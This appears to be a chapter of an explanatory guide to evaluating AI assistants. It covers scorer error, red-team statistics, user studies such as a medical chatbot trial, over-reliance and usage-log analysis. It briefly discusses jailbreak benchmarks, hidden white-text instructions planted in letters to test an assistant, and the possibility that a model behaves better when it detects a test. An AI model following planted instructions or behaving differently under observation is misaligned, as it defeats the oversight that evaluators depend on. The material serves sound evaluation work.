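The team has to write down what counts as a failure before it looks at any results. Otherwise, it could choose a threshold that makes the assistant pass. A workable definition might be "the assistant ranks the application more than 50 places below the position that two experienced caseworkers agreed on, in a queue of 500", whereas "the assistant ranks the application too low" is too vague to test.

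Loose definitions are common in published research. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attempts to make language models produce harmful text. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The team then ran eight of these papers' automatic scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two models. Human marking gave failure rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the scorers' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The scorers also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, although human marking showed little difference between the two models.

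The scorers disagreed for several reasons. One had no category for misinformation, so it passed many fake news stories. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another scored responses from 1 to 5, and the failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures, but 1.3% if only a 5 did. One person produced the human reference, so the study gives stronger evidence that the choice of scorer matters than it does about which scorer is right.

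A small amount of algebra shows what scorer error does to a reported rate. Let $f$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the scorer catches, and $c$ the share of good answers that it correctly passes. The reported rate $R$ combines real failures that the scorer catches with good answers that it flags by mistake:

$$R = f s + (1-f)(1-c)$$

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports error rates for its scorer, which judges how systems respond to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The scorer missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so $s = 0.836$ and $c = 0.621$. At these rates, a system that truly fails 5% of the time would get a reported failure rate of about 40%. If that true rate doubled to 10%, the reported rate would rise only to about 42%. The scorer faced unusually difficult material, including encoded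 text and stories, and its developers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer hazards. The paper warns against reading the resulting rates as precise and instead compares each system with a fixed reference.

If the assessors know $s$ and $c$, they can work backwards to the true rate:

$$f = \frac{R + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which it states for the rate of correct answers. To estimate $s$ and $c$, assessors have people mark a sample of the outputs and compare those marks with the scorer's. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human-marked answers give an uncertainty range ten percentage points wide. That might be precise enough for a system that is right 30% of the time, but it is far too wide for a failure rate near 5%.

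The correction also magnifies estimation errors when the scorer is poor. With the jailbreak scorer's values, an error of three points in $c$ would move the corrected failure rate by about six points. A random sample of outputs also contains few failures from which to estimate $s$. The office can add failures deliberately, such as letters with the wrong deadline, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

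A check of the scorer on one model may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model mark two others' answers to biology questions. The scorer's $s + c - 1$, which is 1 for perfect scoring and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using error rates measured on only one, the better model could look worse, with apparent confidence. The office would need to check its scorer again after an update to the assistant.

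The office can avoid the problem in many of its tests. A simple program can check the appeal deadline in a letter against the right date. Two caseworkers can mark a few hundred rankings in less time than it would take to validate an automatic scorer. They should mark separately first, because people also disagree. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the correlation between two human graders' turn-by-turn scores was only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

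### Report results by group and kind of request

Suppose the office tests 400 applications and 17 fail, a rate of 4.25%. Of the 360 English applications, 9 fail (2.5%), and of the 40 Somali ones, 8 fail (20%). A Somali-speaking household faces eight times the risk of an English-speaking one, which the overall rate does not show.

Forty applications are too few to measure the Somali rate well, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 35%. Assessors can narrow it by testing more Somali applications than their share of the real queue, for example 200 from each group. The overall average then means even less unless they reweight the results to match the real mix of uses.

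Results can differ just as much between kinds of request. In Larsen's experiment, for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, at least a fifth of the responses departed from the model's most common decision. This happened for none of the requests about self-harm, but there were only 15 of those, so the zero is weak evidence. The housing office should report results separately for ranking, answering questions and drafting letters, and for each language within those tasks. It should choose these categories before testing, because among 40 possible subgroups, about two will look unusual at the 5% level by chance.

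### What zero failures shows

Sometimes a test finds nothing wrong, and a supplier may then describe the failure rate as zero. To see what the result supports, suppose that the system fails on each test with probability $p$, and that the tests are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Now find the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

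$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A failure rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 failures in a year with 10,000 applications like those in the test.

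The rule holds only if the scorer catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the office has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.6% to 0.75%.

The assumption of independence usually matters more. Suppose the office made its 500 test applications from 50 templates, each in ten versions with different names, dates and wording. If the assistant handles one version of a template well, it will probably handle the others well too, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated applications. A standard correction uses the number of versions per template, $m$, and the correlation between results within a template, $\rho$:

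$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{500}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 91$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 tests give about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to about 3.3%. Producing more versions from the same 50 templates would barely help the office, because the effective number of tests would never exceed 100. Spreading the 500 tests over 250 templates, with two versions each, would raise the effective number to 333.

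The corrected number is approximate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of tests, along with a second bound from a statistical model of the clustering. One such model, the beta-binomial, lets every template have its own failure rate. For these 50 templates, it gives a bound of about 2.0%. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but under both, the simple rule made the assistant look several times safer than the evidence supports.

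If nothing failed in a run, the office can't tell from it whether failures come in clusters. It has to estimate the correlation $\rho$ from an earlier version that did fail sometimes, or assume a high value. The most cautious choice is $\rho = 1$, which counts each template once and gives a bound of about 6%.

### What a red-team result can prove

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A red team might hide instructions in a medical letter, or ask a chatbot for help with a crime in 500 different ways. Kaur turns the question of what such a test shows into one about odds. Before the test, the decision-maker has some belief about whether the system fails at an unacceptable rate, $p_u$, or an acceptable one, $p_s$. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

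$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A value near 1 means the test has changed almost nothing. In the main examples, Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable rate and considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

Suppose a decision-maker starts with even odds that the system is unacceptable, and the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100. A clean result multiplies those odds by about 0.07, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%. These figures assume that an acceptable system fails at half the unacceptable rate. Assuming a safer acceptable system would make the test look only slightly stronger. Even if that system never failed, the probability in the 1 in 1,000 case would still be 37%.

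The formula can also be turned round to give the number of independent tests that a clean result needs:

| What the clean result should achieve | Unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 | Unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 |
| Give an unacceptable system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 |
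| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 |

Which row to use depends on how much worse it would be to launch an unacceptable system than to delay an acceptable one. If it would be 100 times as bad, the odds that the system is unacceptable should be below 1 to 100 before launch. Starting from even odds, that requires the last row. If it would be ten times as bad, the third row is enough. Comparing two systems takes many more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new release has halved a failure rate of 1 in 100, the office would need about 3,700 tests of each release.

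One observed failure does not always outweigh a clean result. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, a system failing at that rate should produce about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing none would be surprising. Even a single failure would count in the system's favour, cutting the odds that it is unacceptable to about a seventh of what they were. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 750, a single failure is stronger evidence against the system than a clean run of 520 is for it. This kind of testing is impractical for very rare harms. If the unacceptable rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that the system is unacceptable.

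Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the system under test, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall to a ninth of what they were, and a fixed list would need around 4,400 prompts to match that at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable systems too, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur uses these invented figures to explain why an attack's success rate isn't enough by itself. Testers also need to try the attack on a system known to have the weakness, and preferably on one known to be sound.

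The housing office could do this with the hidden white text by running the same doctored letters against a copy of the assistant with the protections turned off. If the letters don't fool that copy either, their failure against the real assistant shows only that they were poor attacks. An attacker who tries 100 variations, each based on the last response, has run one campaign rather than 100 independent tests. All of these figures will overstate the evidence if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

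A large enough test can still cover the wrong things. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only about 0.06 when compared with the real questions. Part of this gap may reflect how varied ordinary questions are. The real questions also came from general use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which their designers wanted to imitate. To measure that, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

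A system could pass every prompt in a benchmark and still fail on most real ones if the benchmark leaves out the kinds of prompts the system handles badly. The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Applying it to real use requires a separate argument that real inputs resemble the test inputs.

Kaur accepts these criticisms of safety benchmarks but disagrees with critics who conclude that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur compares them to drug trials. After small trials failed to reveal the dangers of drugs such as thalidomide, regulators required trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make. By the same reasoning, a laboratory can calculate before a test that 520 independent prompts without a failure would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 on prompts of that kind, but poor evidence against 1 in 1,000.

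That reply is persuasive about sample size, which the formula covers. It is a weaker answer to critics who doubt that the prompts resemble real use, or that a model that refuses one wording of a request will refuse another. Kaur treats both as separate conditions that a test must meet. The harm rates in the examples are also assumptions, since few measurements have been published for current models.

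Published results often omit even basic counts. Among nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. In that result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of bad responses, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

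The housing office can avoid this by stating the unit, the counts and the assumptions together: "On 20 January we ran 500 Somali applications, made from 50 templates, once each through release 3.2. Two caseworkers found no misranked applications. Allowing for similar results among applications from the same template, we cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3% for applications like these. We did not test handwritten letters."

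## Studying people as they use the system

Even a flawless test of the assistant's rankings wouldn't show what caseworkers do with them. A caseworker decides which question to type, how much of the answer to read, whether to believe it and what to do next. An accurate system can lose its advantage at any of these points, though an alert user can sometimes make up for a poor system's errors. Assessors therefore can't calculate how well people will do with a system from how well it does alone.

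### A medical chatbot and its users

The best-documented example comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

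The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups, each similar in make-up to the national population. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

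| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On average, the share fell from 94.9% to about 69% once a person had to describe the case, then to below 34.5% once that person had to draw a conclusion. If every correct final answer came from the conversation, then

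$$0.69 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

where 0.69 is the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition and 0.50 is the share of those in which the user passed it on. A model that scored 100% alone would not necessarily improve either factor.

Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

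The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that over 40% of people who used search tools named one, compared with about 35% of chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, not significantly different from the control group. Without a control group, a team might have concluded from the 35% figure that the chatbots helped at least somewhat.

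To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. In two other conversations, GPT-4o received very similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised one user to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

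Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Two of the models started with a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify such problems but too few to measure how common each one is.

A caseworker could lose information in the same way. If they ask "Is there a medical letter?", they may get a correct "yes" but not learn about the operation next week that makes the case urgent.

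### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, about conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

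The team then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, doing better than people on both. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their average score on a scenario only weakly predicted how often people chose the right action in it, and did not predict how often people identified a relevant condition, so the team could not have relied on the simulation to find the scenarios where people would do badly.

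Later comparisons outside medicine point to some reasons. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. They also often gave the system better ratings than people did.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of retail customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The system's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points between simulators. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An office that wants to know how Somali-speaking applicants will fare should therefore be especially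 reluctant to simulate them.

Simulated users are still convenient for repeating the same test after every update. Before relying on them for anything more, an office would need to check how closely they match real users, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for doing so.

### Objections and later evidence

The medical study tested models from 2024, so its results may not hold for newer ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better. The models alone already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add little. To help users more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its answers more clearly.

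In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave three newer models four scripted cases that open with a vague complaint (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping insulin. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened when the models were instructed to ask questions first, but even then, only one of the three immediately asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication.

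The runs show that newer models can still give advice too early, and that a few lines of instructions can change this. With twelve runs per condition and no real patients, they can't show how often models give advice too early in practice. The housing office could try similar instructions that have the assistant ask caseworkers what they need the answer for.

A system that leads the whole interview may do better still. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which takes a medical history before it suggests diagnoses. One hundred patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment in 2025. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

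This weakens the case that people can't give a chatbot the information it needs, because these patients had real symptoms and AMIE drew out enough detail to produce useful lists. It doesn't show whether people correctly interpret what a chatbot tells them, because the researchers scored AMIE's lists rather than what patients concluded from them. The study also had no control group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

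Another objection is that Bean's participants were acting. A real patient can feel where it hurts, which makes follow-up questions easier to answer, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The participants had little at stake and no training in how to use the chatbots. The control group had just as little at stake, so low stakes don't easily explain why chatbot users did worse. The lack of training is a stronger objection when the users are caseworkers, whom an office can train, than when they are the public. The control group would also be different today, because AI-written summaries in search results were still in limited use in 2024.

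The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. Longer lists were more likely to include a relevant condition, so if the models alone listed more conditions than the 1.33 that people listed on average, part of the drop from 94.9% comes from list length. This problem does not affect the choice of a single course of action, where the fall was smaller, from 56.3% to below 44.2%.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested advice without having participants converse with the chatbot. They showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms, asked what they would do, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and asked again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's. These data also date from 2024, but they show that advice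 can improve people's decisions, and that a chatbot's advice may fail to do so even when, as here, it has the full description of the symptoms.

Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* lists a larger Chinese trial, in which 6,360 people answered medical questions before and after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Its results don't appear to be public yet. It is well established that people using 2024 models made worse decisions than the models' knowledge would allow, but the size of this gap for current models is still uncertain.

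### Choosing a method

Assessors can study users in several ways, and a cheap method may be enough for the decision at hand.

| Method | What it can show | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised study | Whether people do better with the system than without it | Realistic cases with agreed answers, and hundreds of responses | People act out a case in one short session, and an average can hide a group that does worse |
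| Observed pilot | What happens with real cases in real work | Months of supervision, and some risk to the people involved | Volunteers differ from other users, and people take more care when somebody is watching |
| Interviews | Why people trust, ignore or misread an answer | A few hours per person, including analysis | People misremember what they did or give the answer they think is wanted |
| Diary | How use changes over weeks, and what people do outside the system | Steady effort from participants | People skip entries and report only what they noticed |
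| Large panel | How use varies between many people and several systems | Shared software, staff and sponsors | Panel members and their tasks may differ from an office's own |

A randomised study can be cheaper than its reputation suggests. Paying the 1,298 participants in the medical study £2.25 each cost about £2,900, though the seven doctors' time and the software probably cost more. The AMIE pilot ran from April to November to complete 100 conversations, and a doctor watched every one. The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits in that period, but only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part, and the researchers had to double the payment halfway through.

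The pilot revealed problems a simulation would have missed. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The team also switched to a faster model after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so the 90% figure covers two configurations.

Interviews are most useful early on, when assessors don't yet know what to measure. Kopka and colleagues asked 24 people to say what they were thinking while they used ChatGPT or Ada. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some accepted advice because it matched what they already believed. The participants were family, friends or contacts of the interviewers, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

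People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before it answered. This result is encouraging for systems that lead the interview, but it doesn't show that those people would make better decisions with such a chatbot.

A diary study can record what people do when they are away from the system. *More than Decision Support* (2026) reports on a diary study of patients who used chatbots. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes the study as lasting four weeks and involving Chinese patients. Participants reported which chatbot they had used that day, why, and how it had affected their mood, and they supplied a transcript. Those who had also seen a doctor compared the doctor's advice with the chatbot's. Stored conversations can cover far more people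 but rarely show what happened at the doctor's. In the housing office, caseworkers could use a diary to note when they ignored the ranking and whom they asked instead.

Large panels try to combine this kind of detail with scale. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, or FRAME, based at Virginia State University. They distinguish three layers of evidence:

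- Abstract knowledge shows what a model can do in principle. It comes from benchmarks and similar tests.
- Contextual knowledge shows what happened in one setting. It comes from pilots, audits, user research and incident reports.
- Systematic knowledge shows how effects build up across many settings and over time. It comes from long field studies and monitoring at several sites.

For example, a field study that Schwartz and Waters cite found that workers using AI took on broader jobs and worked on more tasks at once, whereas a benchmark might suggest that an AI tool will save office workers time. Only evidence from many workplaces could show whether the study's finding is typical.

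In FRAME's planned "testing sandbox", thousands of remote participants will work through set tasks with commercial AI systems. The software will log whether they use or ignore the AI, how many steps they take, and whether they overrule it or go back to their old way of working. Participants will also describe where they got confused or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions will cover the same tasks, and people and a language model will label both sets of results using the same criteria. A "metrics hub" will turn the results into indicators for decision-makers, such as how much rework a tool causes or how its success rate varies between languages.

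The scripted sessions are a good idea because they would show, for many products, what the medical study showed for one use: the gap between how a system performs alone and how it performs with users. But FRAME is still a plan, with no trial results. Its participants would also do set tasks for a panel, so the sandbox has the same weakness as Bean's acted scenarios, on a larger scale. A tool that works well for panel members with an invented housing application may still fail a caseworker with a full waiting room.

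The housing office doesn't have to wait for FRAME. It could interview six caseworkers, then run a small randomised study on closed files for which two experienced colleagues have already agreed the correct priority. Each of 30 caseworkers could judge 20 files, 10 with the assistant's ranking and 10 without, with the two sets swapped for every second caseworker. Comparing each caseworker's judgements with and without the ranking would reduce the effect of differences in skill between caseworkers. If the results are good enough, the office could then run a short observed pilot.

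### Measuring over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong answer from it that they would not have reached on their own. Assessors can't detect this from the overall rate of agreement, just as they couldn't from the rail operator's override rate. They need cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong, and each person's judgement before and after seeing the advice, as in the German study.

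Suppose caseworkers judge 200 closed files. The assistant is right about 170 of them and wrong about 30. The invented results are:

| Files judged correctly | Assistant right (170 files) | Assistant wrong (30 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the ranking | 145 | 24 |
| After seeing the ranking | 160 | 9 |

With the assistant, caseworkers corrected at least 15 errors and made at least 15 new ones. These changes cancelled out, so the total number of files they got right was 169 both before and after, and their accuracy stayed at 84.5%. If the 30 files the assistant got wrong mostly contain long medical letters, then decisions became less accurate for households with serious illnesses and more accurate for other people. The flat result for ChatGPT in the German study could hide similar gains and losses.

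If no caseworker corrected a judgement on the 30 files that the assistant got wrong, the over-reliance rate is the share of the 24 correct judgements that its advice overturned:

$$\frac{24-9}{24} = 62.5\%$$

The opposite problem is under-reliance, when people reject good advice. Caseworkers were at first wrong about 25 of the files that the assistant got right and stayed wrong about 10, or 40%, assuming nobody abandoned a correct answer. An office that looks only at over-reliance might train its staff to distrust the assistant and lose the benefit along with the harm.

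Caseworkers ended up wrong about 21 of the 30 files that the assistant got wrong. That is the same 70% as in the earlier estimate of delayed households, but caseworkers had been wrong about 6 of those 21 files before they saw the ranking, so only the other 15 errors can be attributed to the assistant.

Asking caseworkers for a first judgement makes them read the file properly, and they may then stick to what they wrote. In normal work, however, they see the ranking before they open anything. The office should therefore have another group see the ranking from the start. If that group follows wrong rankings more often, the before-and-after test has understated how often caseworkers follow them.

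### Whether reviewers catch errors

Organisations often respond to the risk of AI errors by having a person check every output. Assessors can test how well this works by planting known errors among correct outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes such an experiment with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which were the largest. They also rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the system's. Assessors should therefore measure separately whether reviewers notice an error and whether the final decision changes.

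In the housing office, about 400 applications a year include a long medical letter, and the assistant wrongly ranks about 60 of them low. Reviewers with the same catch rate would find 26 of those errors and miss 34, and the missed errors would carry through to the final estimate of harm. Reviewers would also query 34 of the 340 correct rankings, so more than half of their queries would be unnecessary. A busy caseworker might soon stop making them.

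In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors caught a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

People can also review better with AI than without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on a tool for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when the person sued doesn't respond. People who used the tool to check whether requests met the legal requirements were faster and more accurate than people who worked alone. They made 62% fewer errors about one requirement, the balance of the debt, and 47% and 48% fewer about two others.

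The type of task may explain much of the difference. The legal tool gave citations, so a reviewer could check a date or an amount against the document, but a priority ranking has no single page to check it against. The housing office could make review easier by having the assistant show which sentences in a letter affected the ranking. It could then repeat the test to see whether caseworkers catch more errors or merely feel more confident.

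For its own test, the office should use copies of closed files, so that no planted error can reach an applicant. The errors should resemble those found in earlier testing, such as a missed third page or an old appeal deadline, and the office should report the results for each type. Sixty planted errors would give only a rough estimate of the share that caseworkers catch. If they caught 26, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 56%.

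The test should also use a normal workload, with errors as rare as they are in practice. Caseworkers who find a mistake in every third file will keep looking for more, but they may look less carefully in a week when 200 files contain only two mistakes.

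## Learning from records of real use

A user study takes place under arranged conditions. Once caseworkers use the assistant on real applications, even in a trial, they leave records of what they do outside a study. Assessors can use these records to correct their guesses about who uses the system and for what.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | What people ask, in their own words and languages | It stops when the person closes the window |
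| Tool calls (actions the system took, such as opening a file) | Which files and functions people rely on | It rarely shows why, and shared logins hide who |
| Corrections, such as overruled rankings and edited letters | Where staff disagreed with the system | Staff correct only the errors they notice and have time for |
| Complaints | Harm to people who never used the system | Many people don't know that AI played a part |
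| Abandoned sessions | Where people stop | Some leave because they already have their answer |
| Incident reports | How a rare, serious failure unfolded | Ten reports could come from 20 cases or 2,000 |

Assessors can often check one record against another. Anthropic had a model read transcripts of Claude Code sessions and label what happened in each, then compared the labels with automatic records of added or deleted lines. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes. The housing office could similarly check whether sessions labelled "drafted a letter" left a saved letter. A mismatch might mean that the label was wrong or that a caseworker copied the text into another program.

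### How Anthropic Insights groups conversations

A popular chatbot handles more conversations than anyone could read, and many of them are private. AI companies therefore use models to read and sort them. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights, which the company called Clio until August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the paper that introduced it, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

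1. Researchers choose a random sample of conversations and write questions about them, called facets, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. Claude answers every question for every conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software fills in simple facts, such as the number of messages.
3. The tool converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
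4. It drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
6. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
7. The tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

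Analysts see only the groups and their sizes. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To measure the tool's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. The tool identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. But artificial chats may be easier to sort than real ones, as the Warsaw students' one-word questions suggest. The test also covered only topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which Tamkin and colleagues had not validated.

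To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues followed 5,000 real conversations through the process and found no private information in the final groups. The tool offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because formal privacy methods are hard to apply to free text.

The rule that people don't read conversations also applies to research, but safety enforcement works differently. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, explains that the company's safety staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations to individual accounts. In one case they found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer who read them one by one would probably have missed the network.

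### Three outside teams study Claude users

In spring 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies with the tool: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by external researchers on an AI company's own usage data.

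Each research team wrote its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the tool could use. The teams tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them, and could then revise them again. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations for each team from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary Claude app, and METR studied Claude Code. The researchers received only the groupings of conversations and the counts.

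The Stanford team studied what work people bring to Claude and how they divide it with the model. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate tasks for which they have little accountability and keep consequential ones, which affect others or are hard to undo. The team found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

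Anthropic reports that people directed the work themselves in almost three out of four conversations and used Claude as a helper, so "delegated" may be too strong a word for what the team found. People usually changed what Claude wrote instead of copying it word for word. People and Claude often misunderstood each other, but this could help by making people clarify what they wanted. Even when people were directing the work, they varied in how well they understood what Claude produced.

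The finding should worry an assessor who has excluded legal questions from the scope of a general chatbot because the terms of use discourage them. It is less reliable as a measurement, because Claude decided which tasks were consequential and the published accuracy test did not cover that judgement. The conversations also can't show what people did with Claude's outputs afterwards, such as whether they sent the letter or signed the contract. Anthropic built a separate tool that interviews users partly for this reason.

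The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic published its account in August. Oxford found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so cheerful users may have prompted the warmth. METR's preliminary analysis suggested that newer models save users more time. It relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, which correlated with developers' known completion times from an earlier study.

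### Why a small change of wording matters

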